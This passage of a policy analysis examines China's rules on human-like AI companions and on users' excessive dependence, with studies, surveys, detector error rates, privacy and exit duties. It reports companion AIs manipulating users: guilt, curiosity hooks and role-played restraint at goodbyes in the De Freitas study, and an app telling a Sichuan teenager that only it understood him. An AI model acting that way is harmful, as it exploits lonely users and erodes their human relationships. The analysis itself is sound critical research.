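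Mood modification was the most common sign overall and appeared in 38% of exchanges with romantic partners. Salience appeared in 32% of exchanges with "soulmates" and 29% of those with romantic partners. Damage to daily life was most common with coaches (25%), followed by guardians (19%) and friends (17%). If this is right, users most often connect trouble in the rest of their lives with companions that look less intimate. A rule that covered only romantic companions would miss many of these users.

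The percentages may not measure addiction, because the study looks at single exchanges, while a real addiction would involve several of the signs in one person over time. In one of the study's examples, a user sent an AI boyfriend a picture of a burrito and was then blushing and distracted at work. The researchers count this as both salience and mood modification, but a new crush on a person can have the same effects. Mood modification is a particularly weak sign on its own, because companion apps are meant to cheer people up, and people also use music or phone calls for that.

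Agarwal and colleagues also relabel tolerance as "attachment to chatbot", while still describing it as escalating use. Attachment and escalating use need separating, because a person can have one without the other. The widow is attached, but has talked for the same hour every evening. When human annotators checked a sample of 40 exchanges, the model's labels for addiction signs matched theirs 80% of the time. People may ask an AI for coaching because their lives are already in disorder, so the coaching may not have caused the high figure for coaches.

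The second study, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), concerns teenagers. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi started with 895,600 posts from 260 communities and used search terms and a language model to select those that teenagers had probably written about relationships with AI. They ended with 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts, which they grouped by theme and read closely.

They describe dependence by what the user gives up. One user was on the system almost every day and gave up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. Another had a panic attack after waking to find the site unavailable, much like the invented student. A third felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, though they knew it was not real. But a fourth had practised romantic conversations with an AI, which gave them the courage to tell a crush how they felt. Romantic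 role-play seems to have held one teenager back from a human relationship and helped another into one, and counting messages or romantic words would probably not distinguish the two cases.

These accounts are good evidence of the forms dependence can take, but not of how common it is, because the search deliberately favoured posts that combined attachment with distress or social problems. The largest of the seven themes, with 1,730 posts, covers the moral, social and academic harms of dependence, which such a search was bound to find. The researchers also did not verify anyone's age. In a test on 1,000 posts, the model was usually right when it labelled a post as a teenager's, but it missed about a quarter of the posts teenagers had written.

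### What the Chinese surveys asked

Chinese commentators more often cite surveys of pupils, which are at least an attempt to count. The best known is by the China Youth and Children Research Center. *AI adoption common in schools, survey finds* (Zou, 2026) reports that it ran from June to August 2025 in seven regions, including Beijing and Guangdong. Sun Hongyan, who led the survey, gave fuller figures to People's Daily in August 2026. Of 8,563 primary and secondary pupils, 61.7% had used AI. Most used it for homework (71.0%), while 35.2% chatted with it or told it private thoughts.

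The result that alarmed people is that more than a fifth wanted to talk only to AI, but the press has reported it in at least four ways:

| Report | How it describes the pupils |
|---|---|
| CCTV, December 2025 | Over 20% "tended" to chat only with AI and were unwilling to talk with real people |
| Xinhua, July 2026 | Over 20% "only wanted to chat with AI" |
| 董, July 2026 | Over 20% said so when facing troubles |
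| People's Daily, August 2026 | 21.5% chose "only want to chat with AI, not with real people" |

None of these reports includes the question or the other possible answers, and the questionnaire does not appear to be public. The differences in wording matter because a child who tends to prefer AI, a child who prefers it when upset and a child who has given up on people are in very different situations. The condition about troubles in 董's version probably comes from another result. In the People's Daily article, 46.4% of the pupils who used AI would confide in it instead of the people around them when something bothered them, and the 21.5% follows as a separate answer.

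It is also unclear whether the 21.5% refers to all pupils or only to those who had used AI, as the 46.4% does. The first reading gives about 1,840 pupils, and the second about 1,140, or roughly 13% of the whole sample. Even the lower figure is large enough to take seriously, but it measures a preference at one moment and does not establish that these children had stopped talking to anyone or could not cope without AI.

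The same survey found that more than a fifth of minors wanted to rely on AI rather than think for themselves, according to CCTV. The Chinese verb for "rely on" is 依赖, which is also the word for dependence in the Measures. A pupil who copies answers from a chatbot depends on it in a sense but has no emotional bond with it, so figures on "AI dependence" can easily combine two problems that call for different remedies.

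The Wenzhou survey comes closer to measuring addiction, because its figure of about 13% refers to adolescents whose normal lives suffered from their use of AI. A team from the city's Kangning Hospital carried it out, but the only available account seems to be one sentence in 董's commentary, which omits the questions, the date, how the team chose the pupils and what counted as harm to normal life. Since the figure covers AI of every kind, it is at best a rough upper limit on the share of Wenzhou's adolescents whom companion apps have harmed.

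Adults have received less attention. In a July 2026 poll of university students by China Youth Daily, over 70% regarded AI as someone to chat with, and 23% chatted with it often, in some cases treating it as a close friend. The most common reason for confiding in it was that it is always online, even in the middle of the night (53%), followed by embarrassment about telling friends (46%). Confiding is a normal part of attachment, and the poll does not seem to have included a question about whether anyone wanted to stop.

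### Three standards for "excessive"

People disagree about what makes dependence excessive, so better surveys would not settle the matter. One view is that dependence is excessive if it stops people from living as they want to. Another is that it is excessive if it causes clinical harm, such as lost sleep, failed exams or severe distress. A third is that it is excessive if the AI replaces contact with other people.

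The three can lead to different conclusions about the same person. China Youth Daily describes a 16-year-old in Sichuan, whom it calls Li Yihang. He talks to an AI app for more than three hours a day, sometimes until three in the morning. He is shy and has few friends at school, and his teachers have told his father how silent he is. The app has told him that he does not need to talk to his classmates and that it alone understands him. Li likes the app because it listens without interrupting or judging him, and he thinks his parents are too busy to listen that way.

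By his own goals, Li's dependence is not excessive, as he gives no sign of wanting less of it. By the clinical standard it may be, since he often cannot sleep, though he may be talking to the AI because he is awake anyway. By the standard of human contact it probably is, though the evidence is mixed, since he was lonely before and his father thinks that loneliness drew him to the AI. The strongest point against the app is that it encouraged him to withdraw from his classmates, which is hard to defend under Article 8 whatever his condition.

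Each standard also has a weakness. People can lose the wish to change along with the ability, so a standard based on their own goals may fail those who are worst affected. Clinical harm is easier for outsiders to check, but it appears late, and draft Article 16 called for providers to act on a mere tendency. The human contact standard covers a slow withdrawal that the user may not notice, but it can also count a contented recluse as dependent, and it is of little use for someone who had no close relationships to begin with. Sun told People's Daily that 80% of parents said they had talked with their child that day, while only 20% of the children agreed. For some of these children, AI may be filling a gap in human contact that already existed.

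Xin Yanyan contrasts American laws, which let users decide how close to get to an AI, with Chinese rules, which try to shape the relationship. This helps explain why governments choose different standards for excessive dependence. The American approach fits with judging dependence by the user's own goals, with clinical harm as a limit in cases such as suicide. In Xin's account of the Chinese approach, users may enjoy an AI's company but not at the expense of their real relationships, which fits with judging dependence by its effect on human contact.

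The best case for the American approach is that outsiders are bad at judging which relationships are good for someone. An official might pity the widow after seeing her screen time, or be alarmed by the novelist's role-play, and be wrong in both cases. Such mistakes are more likely when evidence is thin. According to Xin, California's SB 243 originally included a clause against chatbots that reward users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the evidence of chatbot addiction was too weak to justify government action, and legislators dropped the clause. Later research gives that objection some support, because it describes dependence vividly but does not establish how many people suffer from it. On this view, the state should let adults find comfort where they can until there is clear harm.

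In support of the Chinese approach, Xin argues that the American view hides how weak a user's position is against an algorithm. A choice to stay is less free if the companion has learned what the user wants to hear and pleads when they try to leave. When someone withdraws into an AI relationship, their friends also lose a friend and their children may lose a parent's attention, though none of them agreed to it. Because human relationships fade gradually, a law that applies only once there is a crisis will usually come too late to save them. Xin accepts that the Chinese approach has its own difficulty, because people's values differ and a provider that watches over its users may also override them.

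Age resolves some of the disagreement. Children are still learning how to deal with people who interrupt, refuse and get bored, and they cannot easily judge what they are missing, so loss of human contact is a sensible warning sign even when they are content. For adults, there is a stronger case for asking what they want, and for treating dependence as excessive when they have tried to cut down and failed, or when it is clearly damaging their health or work. By this standard, neither the widow nor the novelist would count as excessively dependent. The student's panic would justify asking how she is coping, but it would not yet be enough to call her dependence excessive.

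However, the Measures use the same undefined term for every age, and the wording of Article 8 suggests a standard based on human contact. This is the hardest of the three standards for a provider to apply, because the provider can read a user's conversations but cannot see whether the user has stopped meeting friends.

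## How a provider could detect dependence

Draft Article 11 explicitly required providers to be able to recognise users' states and assess their emotions and degree of dependence. The final Measures do not include this wording. In City-Yuwa's translation, Article 13 of the Measures requires providers to identify the safety risks users face, and then deals with extreme emotions, serious financial loss and threats to life, but does not mention dependence.

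### What the final text still expects

Anyone who read only Article 13 might conclude that providers no longer have to look for dependence. Two other articles point the other way.

| | Draft | Final Measures |
|---|---|---|
| General duty | Assess users' emotions and degree of dependence (Article 11) | Identify safety risks that users face (Article 13) |
| Required ability | Warn of dependence risks (Article 9) | Warn of the risk of excessive dependence (Article 10) |
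| Trigger for the pop-up | The provider "identifies" excessive dependence or an addictive tendency (Article 16) | The provider "discovers" either one (Article 18) |
| Privacy condition | Protect users' personal privacy (Article 11) | Protect users' right to privacy and their personal information (Article 13) |

The draft's phrase "degree of dependence" (依赖程度) implied that providers would place every user on a scale. The final text requires only a yes-or-no judgment, so providers no longer have to keep assessing every user's mood and attachment.

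"Discovers" probably means that providers must look for dependence but may choose how. A provider might argue that it need not look at all, because a company that never looks will never discover anything. That argument is hard to reconcile with Article 10, which requires every provider to be able to warn of excessive dependence and to strengthen its safety monitoring. Xinhua (2026) summarised the rules in force as requiring platforms to "detect emotional distress", which is broader than the wording of Article 13 but probably close to what the article means in practice.

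### A possible detector, step by step

The Measures do not prescribe a method. Suppose a companion app wants to find users like the student in the earlier example, who chats for only 20 minutes a day but panics when the service is down.

The app would probably start with session length, time of day and how often the user returns, because its servers already record them. The student's sessions are short and she sleeps at night, so the first two signals wouldn't identify her. Her frequency of use might, if she tried to open the app thirty times during a one-hour outage.

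Next come language signals, which require the app to analyse what people write. Three seem particularly relevant to dependence:

- distress at parting, such as begging the character not to go or panicking about an update
- exclusivity, such as telling the character that nobody else understands
- withdrawal from people, such as cancelling plans with friends to stay in the chat

Any of these messages can be innocent. A user may be quoting a song, playing an abandoned princess, or describing a friend's behaviour. Software therefore has to interpret the message in context, and two common tools for this are classifiers and model judges. A classifier is a model trained on examples that people have labelled, and it scores each new message. A model judge is a general language model that receives a written definition and the conversation, and decides whether the definition fits. The judge needs no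 further training, but it costs more per message.

Training a classifier also raises a legal problem. Article 16 of the final Measures bars providers from training models on chat data that counts as sensitive personal information unless the user has given separate consent or another law allows it. Conversations about panic and loneliness may well qualify as sensitive, and the article makes no exception for models that protect users. A provider could ask for consent, but the users who agree may differ from those it most needs to recognise.

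The app then needs a threshold. A user may write "I can't live without you" once after a bad day, so a sensible rule would require repeated signs of dependence, for example on five separate days within two weeks. A lower threshold catches more dependent users but also wrongly flags more users who aren't dependent. No technical method removes this trade-off, and where to set the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

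Finally, a person could check the flagged cases. Cui Jingzi, whose disclosure proposals are discussed above, argues in 法治日报 that a single assessment cannot track dependence that develops gradually. Cui wants continuous monitoring, with human review and a procedure for correcting errors. The Measures provide little for correcting errors. Article 14 gives users classed as minors a specific route of appeal, but adults classed as dependent have only the general complaints channel.

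### How well models recognise the signs

*From Reliance to Overreliance*, the November 2026 study of companion users, is the best available test of the middle steps. The researchers used chat histories that Replika and Character.AI users had donated for an earlier project. They started with 155 transcripts from 130 adults and removed 41 that were only role-play, leaving 114 transcripts from 110 people.

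The researchers used earlier studies to draw up a list of 14 behaviours relevant to emotional overreliance, meaning reliance that becomes compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy. The list includes seeking comfort from the AI itself, letting it decide whether one's feelings are justified, and saying that one has no need to talk to others. A separate list covers 35 kinds of harm, since a user can show these behaviours without being harmed. Three to five people read each transcript and labelled every user message, and a label was kept if most of them agreed. Before they discussed their differences, their median agreement on the 14 behaviours was 0.73, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

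At least one of the behaviours appeared in 72 of the 114 transcripts (63.2%), but in only 9.8% of users' messages. Harm linked to the AI appeared in 12 transcripts (10.5%). A detector that flagged everyone who showed any of the behaviours even once would therefore flag most users, most of whom would show no visible harm. The most common behaviours were also the mildest, such as sharing details of one's private life or treating the AI as a genuine companion, which companion apps encourage. Repetition looks more informative, since five transcripts contained 60.7% of all labelled messages.

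The researchers then asked three open models (Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7) to find the same behaviours. They scored the results with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a detector catches most true cases and raises few false alarms. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one set-up met the researchers' own standard, which included an F1 of at least 0.70.

| Behaviour | Labelled messages | Best F1 |
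|---|---|---|
| Claiming the AI alone can meet one's needs | 16 | 0.957 |
| Letting the AI judge one's feelings | 87 | 0.931 |
| Depending on the AI for comfort | 178 | 0.784 |
| Treating the AI as a genuine companion | 457 | 0.700 |
| Having no need to talk to others | 5 | 0 |
| Returning compulsively | 1 | 0 |

No model found any case of a user losing interest in other people or being unable to stay away. These two failures matter most for China because the behaviors are close to what the Measures mean by harm to real relationships and addictive tendency. There were only six examples of the two combined, so the failures may reflect the sample more than the models. Login times would also reveal compulsive return better than text would.

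A provider should expect worse results than the test's successes suggest, for several reasons. The scores come from the best of many combinations of model and prompt, chosen using the same data they were scored on. The models could also see up to five messages after the one they were judging, which a live detector could not. The researchers removed role-play transcripts by hand, but a Chinese companion app with a lot of costume-drama role-play would have to separate fiction from real disclosures automatically. All the users were English-speaking adults. Dependence builds up over months, but the typical history with usable timestamps covered only a few hours.

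The largest difference is in how common the behaviours were. The researchers gave the models one true case for every four false ones so that they could compare behaviours fairly, and they warn that precision, the share of flags that are correct, would be different in ordinary chat. By a rough calculation, a detector that catches 90% of true cases in such a test, with 90% of its flags correct, wrongly flags 2.5% of the other messages. In the study's full set of 12,726 user messages, 178 showed dependence on the AI for comfort. At those rates, the detector would catch 160 of them and wrongly flag about 314 others, so only about a third of its flags would be correct. For claims of exclusivity, with 16 true cases, about 4% would be correct. The real false-alarm rate might be lower, because half of the false cases in the test were deliberately difficult.

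### When most warnings are wrong

OpenAI has published one of the few public estimates of how many users are affected. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), it reported that about 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed signs of possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company was looking for signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations, which is fairly close to the idea of excessive dependence in China's draft rules.

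Small errors can badly distort an estimate this low. If a detector wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, those errors would make up two-thirds of the figure. OpenAI cautioned that small differences in measurement could change its numbers considerably. The share would presumably be higher on an app that people install for companionship than on ChatGPT, which is a general chatbot.

A hypothetical service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 1,500 (0.15%) are excessively dependent. Its detector flags 90% of the dependent users (its sensitivity) and leaves 99% of the others unflagged (its specificity). These two detection rates are invented and optimistic.

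- Of the 1,500 dependent users, the detector flags 1,350 and misses 150.
- Of the 998,500 others, it wrongly flags 1%, which is 9,985.
- It flags 11,335 people in total, and 1,350 of them are dependent, so about 12% of the warnings are right.

A detector that is right about 99% of ordinary users is thus wrong about roughly seven of every eight people it warns. The reason is that ordinary users outnumber dependent ones by more than 600 to one, so a small error rate among them produces more flags than a high success rate among the few. In general, the share of correct warnings is

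(sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)),

where prevalence is the share of users who are dependent. With sensitivity held at 90%, it changes as follows:

| Share of users who are dependent | Specificity 95% | Specificity 99% | Specificity 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 3% | 12% | 57% |
| 1% | 15% | 48% | 90% |
| 5% | 49% | 83% | 98% |

The bottom row is plausible for a companion app. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, annotators found dependency that they counted as a harm in 6 of the 114 transcripts (5.3%), though people who donate their chats may not be typical. It is unclear which row describes a given Chinese app, and the same detector could be nearly useless on one service and quite good on another.

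Improving the detector's sensitivity hardly helps. If it caught all 1,500 dependent users in the example, the share of correct warnings would rise only from 12% to 13%. Reducing false alarms or checking a group in which dependence is more common would help far more. 董 and 汪 criticise the Measures for using a single criterion to decide which users are vulnerable, and would add mental condition as a factor, which would be a step towards checking such a group. But the provider would first have to learn about users' mental health, which is some of the most sensitive information it could hold.

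Repeated checks would give false warnings to more users. If the detector ran every week and its mistakes fell at random, about 41% of the users who were never dependent would receive at least one false warning within a year. But the mistakes would not be random, so the novelist from the earlier example would probably get a warning every week and the widow might never get one.

Human review could remove many of these errors, but it would be expensive. Spending ten minutes reading the chats of each of the 11,335 flagged users would take about 1,890 hours, most of a working year for one person. A provider that did this every week would need nearly fifty full-time reviewers. ByteDance could afford that, but a small developer with the same duties could not.

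As with the two-hour reminder, the acceptable error rate depends on what the provider does after detecting dependence. An error rate of 12% may be good enough for showing a pop-up, but not for calling the user's parents.

### The privacy objection

To detect dependence from what users say, a provider has to analyse the conversations those users would least want examined. Both versions of the rules require providers to protect privacy while doing this, but neither specifies how.

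Detecting dependence creates a stored judgement about a person's mental state, which staff may see and hackers may steal. Defenders of detection can point out that the provider's computers already process every message in order to reply, but they don't need to store such a judgement to do so. The dependence score would also be valuable to the sales department, because the users who find it hardest to leave are the most likely to pay for more time. Cui recognises the danger in the 法治日报 article, and argues that providers should collect information for risk monitoring only to protect the user and should not gather more of it in the name of safety. The final Measures prohibit emotional manipulation but contain no rule specifically for dependence scores.

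Detection may also alienate the people it is meant to help. If users who value an AI for not judging them learn that it is scoring them for dependence, some will stop mentioning the cancelled plans and sleepless nights that detection relies on.

One reply is to run the analysis on the user's own device. Zhang Li, the law professor, recommends something similar in an interview with 法治日报, saying that companion robots should process data locally wherever possible and not upload it for cloud storage. A phone could store the dependence score locally and show the pop-up without notifying the provider. However, a model small enough for a phone will probably make more mistakes, and the table above shows how much a few more false alarms can matter. Officials would also find it harder to check that the detector works. If the character's replies come from a server, the messages still leave the phone,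 so local analysis keeps only the judgement about dependence private.

A provider could instead look for dependence using only usage signals, without analysing the text. This costs little to run and is much less intrusive, although usage records can still be personal, such as one showing that someone talks to an AI boyfriend at three every morning. It is also less accurate, because a provider going by hours alone would wrongly flag the novelist and miss the student.

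The third option is to ask users directly. An app could ask a few questions every month, such as whether they have tried to cut down and failed, or whether they have lost sleep. This respects people's own view of their lives and needs no surveillance. However, it depends on honest answers from people who may not see the problem or may not want the app to interfere, and many users will close the questionnaire without answering. Self-report might work best combined with usage signals. A sudden rise in late-night sessions could prompt a single question, and the provider would analyse users' conversations only if they agreed. This would miss some dependent users, but nearly everyone else would avoid having a model assess their private conversations.

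Proposed privacy protections may make detection harder still. SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026), a report by a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes a proposed guideline on the personal information of AI users. The guideline would have services offer a privacy mode that prevents cloud transmission and long-term storage of what users write. A cloud-based detector would then have no history to examine for users in that mode. Article 16 of the Measures already lets users delete their chat records, which has a similar effect.

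### TC260's unfinished standard

A technical standard could settle some of this by specifying which signals to use and what error rates are acceptable. The cybersecurity committee TC260 is preparing one, called Basic Security Requirements for Anthropomorphic Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence. It will be mandatory, and the proposal has a basic and an enhanced level. According to SESEC, debates over it have covered over-reliance on AI, the difficulty of preventing risks, and how users can delete what an AI remembers about them. The working group's leaders expect approval for publication in April 2027, nine months after the Measures took effect.

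No public draft appears to set thresholds for dependence. On the day the rules came into force, Fan Kefeng, vice-president of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, told the Economic Information Daily that supporting standards still had to be developed. His institute is TC260's secretariat, so he was in a good position to know. Content labels, by contrast, had a national standard from the first day.

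TC260 published ethics guidelines for AI applications on 19 May 2026. SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005* (2026) lists over-reliance among the risks in the guidelines, followed by nine principles and some general advice. Under the guidelines, service providers should guarantee a right to opt out, collect as little data as they can, and set up ways to intervene in an emergency. The official summary gives no number of hours, score or error rate that would separate ordinary use from over-reliance.

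Ma Yufei, a postdoctoral researcher in law at Renmin University, explains in 法治日报 why such numbers are hard to set. Some legal duties are easy to turn into engineering tests, but others require a judgement about what is appropriate, which no measurement can settle. Ma's main example is the ban on excessively catering to users. A provider can measure time spent, exchanges per day, the share of emotional words and the share of use at night, but these are only indirect indicators and cannot establish whether a service has catered to someone too much. Standards writers instead require procedures they can check, such as time reminders and limits on night use.

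Excessive dependence has the same difficulty. A standard can easily specify how soon a pop-up must appear after a detector flags someone, or how many test conversations the detector must classify correctly. But data alone cannot settle how much reliance on an AI is too much, and somebody has to decide that before anyone can label the test conversations. Ma warns that standards tend to make such choices look technical and neutral, so the more technical a standard becomes, the easier it is to overlook the ethics of the relationship. For example, a threshold of four hours a day would look objective while hiding such a choice.

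Ma wants standards bodies to invite public comment, disclose who has an interest in the outcome, carry out an ethics review, and revise their standards regularly. Ma also wants more of the standards to be mandatory. So far, the labelling standard is the only mandatory one relevant to human-like services, and courts usually treat voluntary standards as a guide to how careful a company should have been, not as duties in themselves.

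Ma also proposes grading services by how strongly they imitate a person, with heavier duties on labels, time management and exit for higher grades. The grade would depend on how developed the character is, how far it caters to the user's emotions, how the product encourages people to return, and how continuous the interaction is. An inspector could assess most of these factors by examining the product, without reading users' conversations or guessing at their state of mind. This would avoid some of the detection problem, but a provider would still have to work out which users should receive the pop-up that Article 18 requires.

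## What a provider must do about dependence

When a provider finds that an adult depends too much on its service, the only response the final Measures specify is a pop-up telling the user that an AI produces the replies. They require stronger steps, such as contacting a relative, only in emergencies. Compared with the draft, they require less for dependent users but put more limits on the product.

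### From a pop-up to a human takeover

The table lists the possible responses from weakest to strongest, using the draft's Chinese text and City-Yuwa's translation of the final Measures. The order is approximate because "necessary measures" could cover almost any response.

| Response | When the draft required it | When the final Measures require it |
|---|---|---|
| Pop-up about the AI | Excessive dependence or addictive tendency (Article 16) | The same (Article 18) |
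| "Necessary measures" to intervene | Extreme emotions and addiction (Article 11) | Major financial loss, or a clear threat to life or health (Article 13) |
| Comforting replies that encourage the user to seek help | Signs of a serious risk to life, health or property (Article 11) | Extreme emotions (Article 13) |
| Contact with a guardian or emergency contact | A clear statement about suicide or self-harm; for older users, any danger to life, health or property (Articles 11 and 13) | Major financial loss, or a clear threat to life or health (Article 13) |
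| Human takeover of the conversation | A clear statement about suicide or self-harm (Article 11) | Never |
| Restricting or ending the service | A user who poses or faces a major safety risk (Article 23) | A service with a major safety risk (Article 24) |

Dependence appears only in the first row of the final column. If a provider judged that the student who panics when her app goes down was addicted, the draft would have required it to intervene in some way. Under the final Measures, she gets the pop-up and, if her panic counts as an extreme emotion, soothing words and encouragement to seek help. Article 10 also requires providers to be able to guide "emotional boundaries" and protect mental health, but it does not specify when they must do so.

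The final text requires more in other respects. Providers must now give comforting replies when a user shows extreme emotions, even if there is no sign of danger to life or property. But they no longer have to prepare reply templates or tell the user how to reach professional help.

The duty to contact a relative now also covers users of any age who face a major financial loss or have already suffered one. It is unclear whether money spent on the app itself counts. If it does, a provider would have to contact a relative when a user has spent his savings on gifts it sells for a character.

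Providers need to know whom to call in an emergency. The draft required contact details only from minors and older users, but Article 12 of the final Measures requires providers to collect necessary information, such as a guardian or emergency contact, from users in general. When a People's Daily writer tried several apps in August, EVE and MoMood asked adults for a name, an identity number and an emergency contact's phone number.

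The rule in the last row also changed in users' favour. The draft would have required providers to restrict or cut off a user with a major safety risk and report the matter to the authorities. The final version concerns faults in the service and drops the reporting requirement. Geopolitechs describes the revision as a shift from "high-risk users" to "high-risk services and functionalities".

### Daum's objection to human takeover

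Singer and Sheehan call the takeover requirement striking and logistically complicated. They also cite Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law, who argues that the problem could get worse if another person suddenly appears in a sensitive conversation the user thought was private.

That seems plausible. Someone who told an AI about suicidal thoughts because they could not face telling a human may feel betrayed when a stranger takes over the chat. They may close the app, and then nobody at the company can help them. But the objection is mainly to the surprise, which a provider could reduce by explaining at registration that staff may step in, or by having the AI ask whether the user would like to talk to a person. If the AI asks, though, some of the users who refuse will be those in the most danger.

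In *What China's Emotional AI Rules Get Right About Chatbot Design*, Sofi (2026), a public policy researcher at Virginia Tech, defends the takeover. He argues that a company offering emotionally responsive AI to millions of people should employ staff for emergencies instead of automating that responsibility. He accepts that software can mistake a phrase like "I'm dying of embarrassment" for a crisis. Given the error rates discussed earlier, a large app would probably send its staff into many ordinary conversations.

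Sofi also gives a reason to distrust automated comfort. In a crisis, therapists are directive: they tell the person to stay away from harmful actions and challenge distorted thoughts. A companion that has agreed with the user for weeks has been doing the opposite. The final Measures rely more on automated replies than the draft did, and they call for those replies to soothe the user. In a crisis, a careful provider would have the companion drop its character and use text written by clinicians.

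The CAC does not appear to have explained why it dropped the human takeover requirement. Geopolitechs sees the change as pragmatic and as one of several places where the final text relaxes rigid operational rules. Providers may still use human staff as one of their "necessary measures".

Daum's worry about privacy also applies to the duty that remains. Contacting a relative reveals a private conversation to someone the user knows, which may be worse than revealing it to a stranger. For example, Article 13 makes no exception for a woman who confides in an AI because her husband is violent, but who had earlier named him as her emergency contact.

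### Limits on the product

Draft Article 9 barred providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction and dependence. Article 10 of the final Measures keeps the list but calls these service goals. The new term may be broader, since it could also cover how a company runs and promotes an app.

Both versions have the same gap because they concern the provider's goal. A company that tunes its characters to bring users back may make them dependent and still truthfully say that dependence was never its goal. An inspector would need internal documents to show that a company did intend it.

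Article 8 partly fills this gap with a rule on conduct, a ban on excessive catering (迎合). The draft banned services that damage relationships but did not mention catering. 段, 王 and colleagues count the new ban among the "red lines" in the Measures. They explain that an AI that is always patient and positive may change what people expect from one another and weaken their ability to get along.

A mother whom People's Daily calls Liu Qin described something similar. Her son began chatting with AI before he started school. When another parent warned him that he was standing at the edge of some steps, he got angry with them for interfering. Liu blamed the AI for always going along with what he said. This is one parent's explanation of one outburst, and small children resent warnings whether or not they use AI. An experiment by Myra Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science*, provides better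 evidence. 董 and 汪 cite it to argue that an AI that sides with its users can affect their willingness to repair or maintain relationships.

The firmest product rule is in Article 14, which bans virtual partners, relatives and similar intimate relationships for minors, even if a parent consents. For other human-like services, children under 14 need the consent of a parent or guardian. Providers must also let guardians receive risk alerts, see an overview of the child's use, block particular characters and restrict spending.

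An inspector can check much of this by opening the minors' mode. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) cites a Beijing Daily investigation that found only four characters left in Maoxiang's minors' mode: a physics teacher, a homework helper, an English teacher and a classical Chinese tutor.

The boundary is less clear for friendship. The Measures do not define an intimate relationship, so with a parent's consent, a provider might lawfully offer a ten-year-old a devoted best friend but not a virtual brother, though the child could become equally attached to either. The ban also works only if the provider knows who is a minor. According to Just Security, Maoxiang's privacy policy of 15 July provided only that the company "may" require age verification. Otherwise, the mode depended largely on users identifying themselves as minors or on a guardian switching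 it on.

### Letting users leave

The draft required providers to stop when a user asked to leave, but only for companionship services. Article 19 of the final Measures extends this rule to all human-like services and also forbids providers from obstructing a user's exit by continuing the interaction (持续互动). This ban matters because a companion can delay a user just by talking, even when the exit button is easy to find.

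De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, measured how often this happens. They tested six popular companion apps with 200 goodbyes each. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with a character and then said it was leaving. Two people judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Share of goodbyes that drew a manipulative reply |
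|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?" Other characters claimed that the user's departure would hurt them, demanded an answer, or hinted at something the user would miss. Some role-played physical restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm.

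The researchers then tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. They randomly assigned the companion's answer. After a polite farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average, compared with 98 seconds and 3.6 messages after "before you go, I want to say one more thing". All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the polite one.

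The study's headline figure, an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, sounds more dramatic than 82 extra seconds. The participants were paid volunteers who had just started talking to the character, so the experiment does not show how the same words affect someone who has talked to a companion every night for a year. But it undermines the defence that people stay because they are enjoying themselves, since curiosity and anger explained the effect and enjoyment did not. In a sample of people who kept writing, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite.

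The curiosity hook looks like a clear violation of Article 19, since it continues the interaction after the user has asked to stop. "You're leaving already?" is harder to classify, because a friend might say it and the user can ignore it. A provider might also argue that "I think I'll head off" is small talk and not a request to exit. A technical standard could settle this by treating any plain goodbye as a request to exit and allowing one short farewell in return.

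The rule would still miss most departures. De Freitas and colleagues examined three sets of conversations and found that only 11.5% to 23.2% contained a goodbye, although the share exceeded half among some of the longest conversations. Other users just close the app. Article 19 does not help users if the character keeps them interested before they think of leaving, or if a notification brings them back an hour later.

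### Are warnings the weaker tool?

Many critics of disclosure rules would rather regulate how companions behave. They argue, roughly, that the product's behaviour produces much of the attachment, that a warning doesn't change that behaviour, and that providers have little reason to change it themselves because they earn money from engagement.

The best-tested claim is that an AI's behaviour produces attachment. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with its user. They used a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to a language model's internal activity to strengthen a trait or subtract to weaken it. The AI's relationship-seeking included showing emotion, claiming life experiences, revealing things about itself and expressing interest in the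 user.

The researchers made five versions of the open model Llama 3.1, ranging from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the ordinary model) to +1 (intensely warm). They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version, which they talked to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the AI remembered earlier chats.

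People who had one of the warm versions were sadder when conversations ended than people who had a cold one, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. They felt more understood by the AI, by about 10 points. They also relied on it more and felt more comfortable telling it personal things, but only by 2 to 3 points. Because people were randomly assigned to a version, the AI's manner must have caused these differences. That is better evidence than the correlations in most studies of companion users.

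The warm versions' lead in how engaging people found them also shrank, from 11 points at the start to 4 by the twentieth session, while sadness at parting grew. Kirk and colleagues looked for people who came to want the AI more while liking it less, which they regard as an early sign of dependency. For every 23 people who had a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed this pattern. When the warm version also discussed personal matters, it was one more for every 11.

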